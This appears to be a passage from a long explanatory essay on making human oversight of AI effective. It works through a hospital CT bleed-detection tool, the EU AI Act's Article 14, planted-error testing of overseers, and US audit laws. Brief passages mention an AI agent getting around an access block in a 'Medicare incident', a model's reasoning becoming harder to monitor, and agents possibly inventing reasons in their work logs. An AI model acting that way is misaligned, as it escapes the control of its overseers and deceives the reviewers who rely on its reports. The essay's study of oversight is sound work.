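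The conditions are harder to meet than they look. The radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment could reject any advice and presumably meant well, yet they would have made a very accurate tool worse. Sterz and colleagues can answer that these radiologists lacked epistemic access, because they didn't know which advice was wrong. But to have that access, an overseer must know how her own judgement compares with the tool's in each case, and few people know that. Much of the design problem is giving overseers epistemic access.

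### A stop button with time to use it

Some controls only seem to work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a broken stop button. A hospital could have a similar fault without knowing it if, for example, a radiologist's override changed the score on her screen but left the patient at the bottom of the list.

Other controls work but come too late. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been in autonomous mode for just under 20 minutes and alerted its driver to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision. That was too little time for the driver to brake.

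A stop button also needs a fallback. If switching off the CT tool would leave 200 unsorted scans and nobody to read them, a sensible radiologist may leave it running even when it is faulty. The hospital therefore has to staff the fallback and rehearse it.

How much time an overseer has depends largely on whether the process waits for her. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) builds on a distinction Johann Laux drew earlier. A person's role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and corrective if the process runs by default but she can change or stop it. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The two roles correspond to levels five and six on a standard scale of automation. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless she vetoes within a limited time.

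Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" only for the corrective role. Someone who must click "approve" on every result is part of the process, and she may click without looking. They say one person can both run a process and oversee it, but they warn that running it can make her lose the detachment she needs to judge it.

What happens to the AI's results when the radiologist is called to an emergency matters more than the terms used for oversight. If the system is a gate, results wait for her approval, whereas if it is a switch, they go out unless she stops them. For bleeding in the brain, the right choice depends on the result. An alarm should go out at once, because delay is dangerous and a false alarm is easy to withdraw. A result of "no bleed" should wait for a radiologist, because it may send a patient home.

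### Outputs that are cheap to check

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A radiologist could miss the problem with the older scanner at any of these steps. Her screen may not name the scanner, which adding the name would fix. But she could still overlook the name if it is in small grey type beside a dozen other labels, or read it and assume that noisy images matter only for very small bleeds.

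An output is easiest to check when it shows the evidence behind it. If a tool for detecting bleeds outlines the area of the scan that raised its score, the radiologist can look there first. But a result of "no bleed" has no area to outline, so the radiologist still has to read the whole scan to find a missed bleed, which is likely to be the most harmful kind of error.

Explanations can make people more inclined to follow wrong advice, but their form seems to matter. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) traced this effect to displays that show how much each feature contributed to the output. People who received explanations based on examples did better, outperforming both the AI system alone and people alone. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people were better at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones when they had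 a source to check or an inconsistency to notice.

On this evidence, the CT tool should show a few earlier scans that resemble the current one, with their confirmed diagnoses. A language model that summarises a patient's history should link each claim to the record, so that a doctor who reads "takes blood thinners" can open the prescription. Links have the same weakness as the outlined patch, because they cannot point to an allergy the summary left out.

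Lumbroso proposes that an AI agent's record of its work should state, for each important choice, what would have changed it. For example, an agent may report that it kept the newer version of a file because the older one still referred to a deleted part of the program. A reviewer can check that reason, whereas "I kept the newer version" offers no reason that she could test. The agent may have invented the reason, but checking it can expose that. The cases Lumbroso gives from his own projects are illustrations, not controlled evidence, so the benefit is still unproven. But the need for checkable records is growing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

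A tool can also give more than one answer. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that offer a set of answers with at least a preset probability of containing the right one. If the set has one member, the system decides alone. If it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, accuracy improved when people could choose only from the set. A tool that looks only for bleeds would in effect answer "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure". But the preset probability is an average over cases like those the designers used to calibrate the system. A tool set to 95% could therefore do much worse on scans from the older scanner, unless the hospital calibrated it separately for each machine.

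### A first reading without the score

Seeing an AI tool's score can change what a radiologist notices in a scan. Sterz and colleagues describe the same effect in a judge who sees a defendant's high risk score and becomes more aware of whatever agrees with it. Designers can counter this effect with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. For example, the tool can delay its answer or withhold it until the user has recorded her own.

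The evidence for cognitive forcing is encouraging but limited. Sterz and colleagues, citing Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), report that making people think about a case first partly counters the influence of the AI system's answer. People also accepted the system less, so a hospital should expect complaints.

Reducing automation bias would also have a limited benefit. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Eliminating it would therefore have left more than half of those errors, and the finding may not apply to brain scans.

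A first reading can also make the opposite mistake more likely, because a person who has committed to an answer may defend it. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study also decided first, and they kept most of their wrong answers even when the advice was right. If the tool is more accurate than the radiologist, this stubbornness could do more harm than automation bias did. One remedy is to give disagreements to a second radiologist, who has no earlier answer to defend.

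First readings also keep the radiologist in practice. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who oversees a warning system in intensive care and gradually adopts its criteria for which patients are at risk. She may think she is judging independently even though she has learned to miss the same patients the system misses. A radiologist who regularly reads scans without the tool, and later learns the confirmed diagnosis, has some protection against this.

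### Attention and workload

An overseer can lack self-control through no fault of her own. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring. The radiologist needs breaks, a reasonable number of scans and a task that keeps her busy, since telling her to concentrate won't help much.

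A workload limit helps only if something happens when the radiologist reaches it. If the software keeps sending her scans, the limit is only advisory. Someone must be responsible for finding another reader or telling the emergency department that results will be late.

Another way to save attention is to select the results that most need review. The radiologist described earlier turned an accurate tool's 10 errors in 1,000 scans into about 34, because she corrected 60% of its errors but made 3% of its correct results wrong. If a filter picked out 100 scans containing six of the ten errors, she would correct 3.6 errors on average and add 2.8, leaving about 9.2 in total. That is slightly fewer than the tool makes alone, and she would review only a tenth of the scans.

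She can catch errors only in the scans the filter selects, and in this example four errors never reach her. If the filter selects the scans the tool is least confident about, she won't see the tool's confident mistakes. The hospital should also give her a random sample of the remaining scans, which takes some time but can reveal the kinds of error the filter misses.

Training can help with attention as well as knowledge. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see a system's errors in training become better at spotting them later, but they also report that the benefits of training are inconsistent across studies. Practice on this tool's known errors seems more promising than a general lecture on automation bias, and radiologists would need to repeat it after every major update.

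### Protecting the person who overrides

The radiologist may see that a score is wrong and still accept it. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let doubtful results stand. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. But people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system just to feel needed.

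Some conflicts arise when one person has two duties. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also correct any unfairness in the tool that ranks them. If the only way to correct it is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, she cannot do both well. On the CT ward, the manager responsible for waiting times should not also decide whether to suspend the tool.

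If the hospital abolished the reports, it would know little about why people override the tool. Lumbroso discusses a study of Virginia judges who, given the same risk score, used their discretion in racially patterned ways. They did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when researchers later analysed many cases together. A better solution is to ask the radiologist for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not she agreed with the tool, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing.

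She also needs to know that a reasonable override will not count against her if it is wrong. There is less evidence for this protection than for the other measures. Sterz and colleagues present many of their claims about accountability as hypotheses, and they expect accountability to make some people more careful and others more stressed. A hospital could test this protection by dropping the report for a few months and comparing the overrides before and after.

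### Several levels of oversight

No radiologist can meet all four conditions for every kind of failure. She sees one scan at a time, so she cannot see that the tool has been getting worse since March. Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework divides the work among several people. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because the activity must be deliberate, a radiologist who happens to stay late and recheck the day's scans is not providing oversight under this definition until the hospital assigns her the job and the time.

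Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer from the oversight layer. In one of their examples, a tool looks for bleeding on head CT scans. The task layer contains the search for bleeds, the tool, the doctors who use it and the clinical protocols. The oversight layer contains the senior radiologist who audits decisions, the safety officers who watch for changes in the tool's performance, and any software that helps them. It also includes the time and communication channels that the hospital gives the overseers. One person can have a role in both layers.

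The oversight layer has at least three levels:

| Level | Who might work there | What they can notice | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | A wrong result for this patient | Correct the report |
| Systemic | A safety officer or the developer | Errors that cluster by scanner or grow over time | Restrict, recalibrate or retrain the tool |
| Compliance | The hospital's compliance officer | A breach of the law or of the contract | Require the hospital or the developer to put it right |

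Baum and Laux recommend this arrangement when the only possible real-time overseer is also part of the decision, such as the radiologist who signs the report. An independent person at another level can supply the distance she lacks. Baum and Laux also suggest showing her where her judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

More levels also give people more chances to leave the work to someone else. When Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation template to a hiring system, they found that responsibility could end up with neither of two official overseers. The hospital should therefore name one person at each level who has to act.

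The framework also distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, such as when the CT tool crashes. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they correct bad outputs without spoiling good ones, well enough that people and the system together do better than either alone. Most of the human-AI combinations in the last section fell short of synergy. A hospital that has practised only for a crash has prepared only for handover, so it shouldn't tell patients that its radiologists catch the tool's mistakes.

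### Designing with the people affected

Human-centred design starts from the people who use a system or are affected by its results. The international standard ISO 9241-210 describes it as a cycle in which designers study the users and their surroundings, state what the users need, produce a design and test it against those needs. They repeat these steps until the design meets the needs, and users take part throughout. For the CT tool, this would mean watching radiologists work a night shift before deciding what the screen should show.

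In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that a system can combine high levels of automation and human control. For example, the CT tool can sort the whole list automatically while a radiologist can still move any patient up or switch the sorting off.

Testing has to measure whether a display makes users more accurate, because they may like one that doesn't. A hospital should therefore count how many of the AI's errors radiologists catch and how many of its correct results they wrongly change.

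Patients also have an interest in the design. Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design*, ran three workshops in which 13 graduate students in AI design and development planned a system to help doctors and patients manage diabetes. One participant wanted people with diabetes to say which everyday problems the system should solve. Another concern raised in the workshops was that a single patient has less power against an insurer or a food company than a patients' organisation does. In one proposal, the system would first remind a patient about a missed insulin dose, and the doctor would call only if the patient didn't respond. These ideas are sensible, but they reflect what designers think patients want.

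A way to contest decisions gives the people affected some power after the design is finished. European data protection law already lets people contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In the hospital, a patient whose headache gets worse after a "no bleed" result should be able to ask for a new reading from someone who has seen neither the score nor the first report. An unconscious patient cannot ask, so her relatives and the emergency doctor need the same right. The hospital should report each successful challenge to the safety officer, because one missed bleed may be part of a pattern.

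The right to contest a decision helps only when somebody suspects an error. A patient who feels well after a missed bleed will not ask for a second reading, so this right supplements the other measures but does not replace them.

### Article 14, ability by ability

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these design requirements law for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that the article requires a human to be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent and trained staff with enough authority.

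Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. Sterz and colleagues compare the list with their four conditions:

| The overseer must be able to | Condition it serves | What this could mean for the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | Accuracy figures for each scanner |
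| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | A first reading without the score |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | An account of what a score of 0.7 means |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control | An override that also corrects the list |
| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Causal power, self-control | A stop button and a staffed fallback |

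The list covers three of the conditions reasonably well, but it has little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because the law deals with actions. Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's heavy penalties encourage compliance. But those penalties fall on the developer and the hospital, and the radiologist may still earn a bonus for signing quickly.

Article 14(4) also requires overseers to understand the system's output but, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it doesn't mention the input. The older scanner causes a problem with the input, so a provider could explain every score clearly and still leave the radiologist unaware that the image was too noisy for the tool.

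The ability to remain aware of automation bias is the hardest to enforce. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer does not match the causes of the bias. For example, the developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans the radiologist must read. It is also difficult to prove that the bias occurred, because for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. That would help, because existing research suggests that telling people about the bias does not eliminate it.

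Baum and Laux nevertheless think that Article 14 may protect people better than the older rule in data protection law against decisions based solely on automated processing. A hospital could satisfy the wording of that rule by having someone approve every result. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, though courts and standards bodies will have to decide how effective it must be.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.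 Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of such products, so the later date probably applies to the CT tool.

Official guidance is also incomplete. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, a hospital or developer cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human to the process. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission took comments until 23 June and had given no clear date for a final version. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says the Commission also planned separate guidelines for 2026 on how to apply the high-risk requirements, which would be the natural place to explain Article 14.

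*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the rules apply, only contracts can settle whether human oversight is real. A hospital buying a CT tool now could require accuracy figures for each scanner, advance notice of updates, and a stop function that the hospital has tested itself.

### The CT workflow, redesigned

With these measures in place, a scan would go through the ward as follows:

1. Before the tool goes into use, the hospital tests it on its own scans and sorts the results by scanner and by patients' age. It excludes small children and the older scanner, and records who set the alarm threshold.
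2. The tool moves probable bleeds to the top of the list without waiting for approval. Since a scan's position would give away its score, the software also moves up a few scans at random.
3. The radiologist reads the scan and records her answer before she sees the tool's.
4. The tool's answer appears, with any suspicious area outlined and a few similar scans whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. If the two answers agree, she signs the report.
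5. If they disagree, a second radiologist decides. She has the patient's history and can order another scan. Until she decides, the ward treats the patient as someone who may have a bleed.
6. When a radiologist reaches her limit for the shift, the software stops sending her scans and the duty manager has to find another reader.
7. A safety officer reviews disagreements and missed bleeds every week. She can suspend the tool without asking the managers who answer for waiting times.
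8. Patients, relatives and treating doctors can ask for a fresh reading.

Would this reduce errors? In the earlier example, the hospital followed the tool on 900 scans and the radiologist on the 100 from the older scanner, which left 30 errors. Suppose the radiologist is again right on 90% of scans, and that her errors are independent of the tool's. On the 900 scans, the two then disagree 106 times and are both wrong twice. The tool is right in 88 of the 106 disagreements, or 83%, so the second radiologist has to do better than that to be worth consulting:

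| Second radiologist is right in | Errors in disagreements | Both wrong | Older scanner | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of disagreements | 21.2 | 2 | 10 | 33.2 |
| 83% of disagreements | 18 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 90% of disagreements | 10.6 | 2 | 10 | 22.6 |

The first radiologist was right in only 17% of the disagreements, so a colleague who only looks at the same image is unlikely to reach 83%. Step 5 therefore gives the second radiologist more information. The calculation is also somewhat optimistic, because the tool and the radiologist may both miss a faint bleed.

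The tool saves no reading time under this design, because a radiologist still reads every scan in full and a second one looks at more than a tenth of them. Patients with bleeds do receive attention sooner, and the ward may make fewer mistakes. A hospital that bought the tool to employ fewer radiologists would have to give up either the savings on staff or much of the oversight.

### When no design is enough

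Some systems, such as a car's automatic emergency brakes, act too fast for anyone to correct them in the moment. But people can set how sensitive the brakes are and revise the setting after seeing how they perform. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight may also be infeasible when many AI systems interact, and that such systems may need limits set before deployment.

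In other cases there is time, but no available person can improve on the system, because it is already too accurate or produces more than anyone can read.

The deployer then has to choose between full automation with other safeguards and no deployment. Appointing an overseer anyway is usually the worst option, because she adds little protection and reassures people who would otherwise ask about the risk. Full automation is defensible if the system alone does better than the realistic alternative, if somebody can detect bad patterns and stop the system, and if no single failure can do very great or lasting harm. Automatic emergency brakes can meet these conditions. An agent that can permanently delete patient records does not, though it might if the hospital removed that ability. In a few fields, such as lethal autonomous weapons, some scholars doubt that human oversight could make deployment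 ethically acceptable.

A small hospital with no radiologist at night may need different oversight for different uses of the same scan-reading tool. It could let the tool raise alarms by itself, since a false alarm means an unnecessary ambulance ride to a larger hospital, while waiting until morning could be fatal. It should not let the tool send patients home by itself if a radiologist elsewhere can read the scan within the hour.

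## How outsiders can verify that oversight works

A hospital that has redesigned its CT ward may look the same from outside as one that only claims to have, because a radiologist signs every report in both. If the ward misses a patient's bleed, she wants to know whether anyone looked at her scan properly. A court hearing her case has to establish what happened to the scan and who could have prevented the mistake. A regulator has to judge whether the oversight works across thousands of scans, most of which nobody complains about. The court needs a detailed record and the regulator needs error rates, so evidence that satisfies one may be of little use to the other.

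### What documents reveal

Outsiders usually start with documents because they are easy to check. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a checklist that an auditor might derive from Article 14 of the AI Act: the overseer has been trained, she has been told about automation bias, and there is a stop button. A hospital could meet all three requirements without finding out whether she notices when the system's scores are wrong. A longer list wouldn't solve this, since there would always be more items to add, from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of her shift. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a deployer can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

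*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways of checking them. For human oversight, the checks include whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, and whether the organisation has defined and documented its oversight mechanisms. An assessor can make the second check by reading the organisation's policies, but must watch operators at work to make the first.

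Gaube and colleagues offer a more demanding kind of document. Their template has fields for the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, and then similar fields for each level of oversight. It also records how the overseers at each level monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The researchers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT scans. Here are some of the entries for head CT, with what an outsider would still need to ask for:

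| Field | Entry in the head CT example | What an outsider should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time overseers | Reporting radiologists, who may override the tool or stop displaying its output | The number of scans each one reads per shift |
| Constraints | Time pressure, interruptions and high workload | The time each radiologist spends on a scan |
| Systemic monitoring | Weekly or monthly review of alert rates, incidents and clusters of overrides | Minutes of the reviews and what changed after them |
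| Power to suspend the tool | Senior radiologists, service leads, safety teams and system designers | The name of the person who decides, and the last time she tested the procedure |
| Weaknesses of the logs | Missing entries; totals that hide clinically important errors | Results sorted by scanner |

A hospital could fill in the template truthfully even if its radiologists had twenty seconds for each scan, because "high workload" covers that. The template is more useful for finding gaps in a plan than for checking whether people follow it. A dated template can also help in court, because it records, before any accident, what the hospital committed to do, which makes it harder to invent a justification later.

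Some workplaces produce much better records than others. In the air traffic control example, the systems log everything controllers do, including what they say to pilots, and engineers can replay an incident. If the radiologist missed a bleed, a court would learn more from a log showing that she had the scan open for four seconds than from her training certificate.

### Reading the override records

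Override rates are easy to count. Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, lists them with usage patterns and complaints as objective measures for evaluating AI systems. The counts may be objective, but they are hard to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that the CT tool is excellent or that the radiologist has stopped looking, and a higher rate is no easier to read. Suppose two radiologists each review 1,000 results from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time:

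| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Correct results spoiled, out of 950 | 28.5 | 53.5 |
| Total overrides | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Errors in the final reports | 48.5 | 98.5 |

A and B both override 5.85% of the results, but A slightly reduces the number of errors and B nearly doubles it. To tell them apart, the hospital has to find out which overrides were right, for instance from later scans or operations.

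An outsider can learn more from which results a radiologist overrides than from the overall override rate. In the earlier example, the tool was wrong on 30% of scans from the older scanner and about 2% of the rest. A radiologist who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct results would override about 20% of the results from the older scanner and about 4% of the others. One who overrides at random would override both groups at about the same rate. The comparison requires the hospital to know where the tool is weak, and a radiologist could also produce the same pattern by distrusting everything from the older scanner. It is still an easy way to find overseers who don't respond to errors at all.

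### Planting errors

Airport security has the same difficulty. Real bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener could never miss one and still be unable to recognise one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software records whether the screener flags the bag, then tells her that it was a test and whether she passed.

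A hospital could similarly slip old scans with confirmed bleeds into the radiologist's list, each with a false result of "no bleed". The software would have to hold back her reports on these scans so that nobody acts on them. Langer and colleagues propose broadly similar studies, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs and override them accurately. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, researchers also gave doctors deliberately wrong advice, but they did so online and with no patient waiting.

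How much a test reveals depends on the number of planted errors. Suppose a radiologist catches 80% of them. If *p* is the share she catches and *n* the number planted, a common formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% range for her underlying detection rate, with *z* = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | about 49% to 94% |
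| 80 of 100 | 80% | about 71% to 87% |

If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and she wrongly changes 3% of its correct results, she has to catch more than 57% of its errors to fix more results than she spoils. Based on the longer test, she probably does, but the shorter test is too imprecise to settle this. A hospital with ten radiologists would need 1,000 planted scans to measure each of them this well. It could pool their results to save time, but the average might hide one radiologist who misses almost everything.

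A test that uses only planted errors is also incomplete, because a radiologist who rejected every result would catch them all. The test must therefore include scans on which the tool is known to be right. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, a radiologist who catches every error but wrongly rejects 3% of the correct results adds about three times as many errors as she removes.

The interval accounts for chance but not for flaws in the test's design. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a hospital can plant only the kinds it has thought of. Radiologists who expect tests may also look harder, which is good for patients on the ward but makes the result a poor guide to wards that run no tests. A hospital has a reason to choose easy cases for its own staff, so an outsider should pick the scans and the dates.

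Such tests are expensive and, as Langer and colleagues note, require experts in psychology or human-computer interaction. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after each software update or change of staff. One option they suggest is to begin with a checklist and test people only if the results are unclear. This would save money, but a ward where nobody notices errors can still clearly pass a checklist, so a regulator should also test some wards at random.

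The method would suit AI agents too. An evaluator could plant a record of an agent getting around an access block and measure how long the company's reviewers take to report it. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI took weeks to find the breach, and that delay mattered as much as whether the company found it at all.

### Whether harm fell

The most direct evidence of good oversight would be that fewer patients are harmed than would be without it. Part of this comparison is easy if the hospital logs both the tool's original answer and the radiologist's final one, because it can then check both against the confirmed diagnosis and count how often she improved the result.

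Many scans never get a confirmed diagnosis. A patient sent home with a missed bleed may go to another hospital or die at home. The most dangerous errors are therefore among the least likely to appear in the hospital's data, unless someone follows up a sample of the patients who were told nothing was wrong.

Measuring harm directly requires a comparison group and many patients. Suppose the tool alone misses five bleeds in every 1,000 scans, and the tool with a radiologist misses two. A study would need about 6,000 scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small hospital might take years to collect them, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the tool.

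Overseers can also make results worse, so nobody knows in advance whether patients are safer with a human check or without one. Leaving some patients without the check is therefore less unethical than it may seem. Several hospitals could introduce the check at different times and compare results as they do. Comparing one hospital before and after is weaker evidence, because a new scanner or a mild winter could also change the figures.

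Some harms have no agreed measure. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy all of them at once. If a monitoring tool finds one kind of unfairness and misses another, people may reasonably disagree about whether the oversight worked.

### What a mathematical proof covers

In formal verification, engineers describe a system in a precise language and prove that it meets a stated requirement in every situation the description allows, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. On the CT ward, they might prove that the software never releases a "no bleed" result before a radiologist has signed it, or that an override always moves the patient up the list as well as changing the score.

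Such a proof cannot establish that the radiologist read the scan before she signed. It also covers only the system the engineers described, so it may fail in practice if they left something out, such as a night shift when another program handles the list. Salehi Fathabadi adds that formal verification of neural networks remains limited in scale. It is therefore easier to prove something about the queue of scans than about how the tool reads them.

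Her larger concern is what she calls "certification theatre", in which a system meets its formal requirements but the people affected can't understand the certificate and the requirements don't address their worries. She proposes "participatory verification" as a remedy. Those affected would help to choose the requirements in workshops, experts would translate their values into formal constraints, and the participants would check the translation and receive the results in a form they can follow. One of her examples concerns self-driving cars at a junction:

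G(pedestrian present → pedestrian safety has priority over traffic efficiency)

G means "at all times". Other constraints require every routing decision to come with a comprehensible explanation and remain open to human override. She also wants to verify that whenever a vehicle takes in evidence about how well a signal performs, it eventually adjusts its trust in that signal. Each party receives a share of the causal responsibility for an outcome, and the shares add up to 1.

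The best part of this proposal is the choice of requirements. Patients might insist that someone read every "no bleed" result before it leaves the ward, while managers might want a limit on waiting times. If these requirements conflict, it is better to resolve the conflict openly than to let an engineer resolve it by accident. The formulas guarantee less than they appear to. A specification can require explanations to be "comprehensible", but only tests with real users can show whether they are. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a vehicle that trusted a faulty signal for ten years before adjusting could still comply. Shares of causal responsibility do not settle who is accountable to the patient, as Salehi Fathabadi seems to accept when she says that attribution is not about blame. She presents the specifications as illustrations, reports no trial of the method, and acknowledges that a few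 representatives would have to speak for what may be millions of users with conflicting values.

### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the assumption that overseers are fallible. Some lack the necessary skill, and others have bad incentives. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy partly because its institutions are built on distrust of those in power. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all give some protection to citizens who risk trusting their officials. Laux derives six principles from this for human oversight. He wrote them mainly for public bodies, but they can be applied to the CT ward:

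| Principle | What it could mean on the CT ward | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The hospital explains in writing why it uses the tool and gives evidence that its overseers are competent | Evidence is harder to produce for fairness than for safety |
| Periodical mandates | An auditor serves a fixed term and then another takes over | The new auditor has less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people judge a disputed result | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
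| Limited competence of institutions (limits on their powers) | No single body controls all the checks | Power may pass to a less skilled body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Patients can appeal, complain and sue | They first need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | The hospital publishes how its overseers work and how they perform in tests | Lay people must be able to understand the results |

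Laux expects every principle to help against bad incentives wherever it applies. He is less sure that the principles improve skill, and rotation may even reduce it. Collective decisions can help with both incentives and skill. A jury of twelve is harder to corrupt than a single juror, and people with different backgrounds may cancel out one another's biases. The AI Act requires two people to confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems. If the aim is better judgement, Laux would add a third, because two people are almost always too few to gain much from combining their views. The redesigned CT ward in effect takes a majority vote of three, since the second radiologist decides between her colleague and the tool.

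The principles can also conflict in the market for audits. Laux suggests that competition between providers of oversight could keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. But he warns that auditors may be lenient with clients who could hire them again. Competition would make this worse if companies chose their own auditors, because the most lenient auditors would win the most business. Competition would work better if a regulator assigned the auditors.

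His most useful proposal for patients is that technical standards should require disclosure of how well human overseers perform. He did not think the draft AI Act he was analysing required anyone to test this. If a hospital had to publish the results of its planted-error tests, patients and referring doctors could compare it with other hospitals.

### Do the new audits test the overseers?

Recent audit schemes in the United States mostly cover the companies that develop the most advanced models. They don't cover the radiologist, but auditors could use them to test the people inside those companies who oversee models and agents.

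The most detailed scheme is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) of 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large frontier developers must publish a catastrophic-risk framework that also covers cybersecurity, internal governance and their own use of their models. From 2028 they must also pay for an annual independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit that covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower wording, under which the auditor examines compliance with the section on frameworks and recommends improvements.

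Under the Illinois law, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law screens auditors for conflicts of interest and provides for publication of their reports. The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

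Whether an Illinois audit tests the overseers depends largely on what the developer puts in its framework. If the developer commits to having staff review suspicious agent activity, an auditor can check that they do, but could find the developer compliant without measuring how much of that activity the staff miss. Whistleblowers, whom the law protects, may reveal more. An employee who knows that reviewers approve everything without reading it can report this, even though an auditor might not find it in the files. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, give monthly updates to employees who use it, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors.

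California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a regulator trace an auditor who had approved several failed systems, but it doesn't test models or overseers, or require anyone to commission an audit.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company could observe how quickly its staff notice an incident and whether anyone acts on staff warnings, but will learn little about the staff if given access only to the models.

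The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to testing oversight, at least in its wording. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Internal controls monitor the models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. A serious external assessment of the monitoring would have to cover the people who do it.

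The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so different companies' results may not be comparable. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump called the approach "self-policing". Outsiders also have less evidence than they do in Illinois, because the auditors report to the company's own board.

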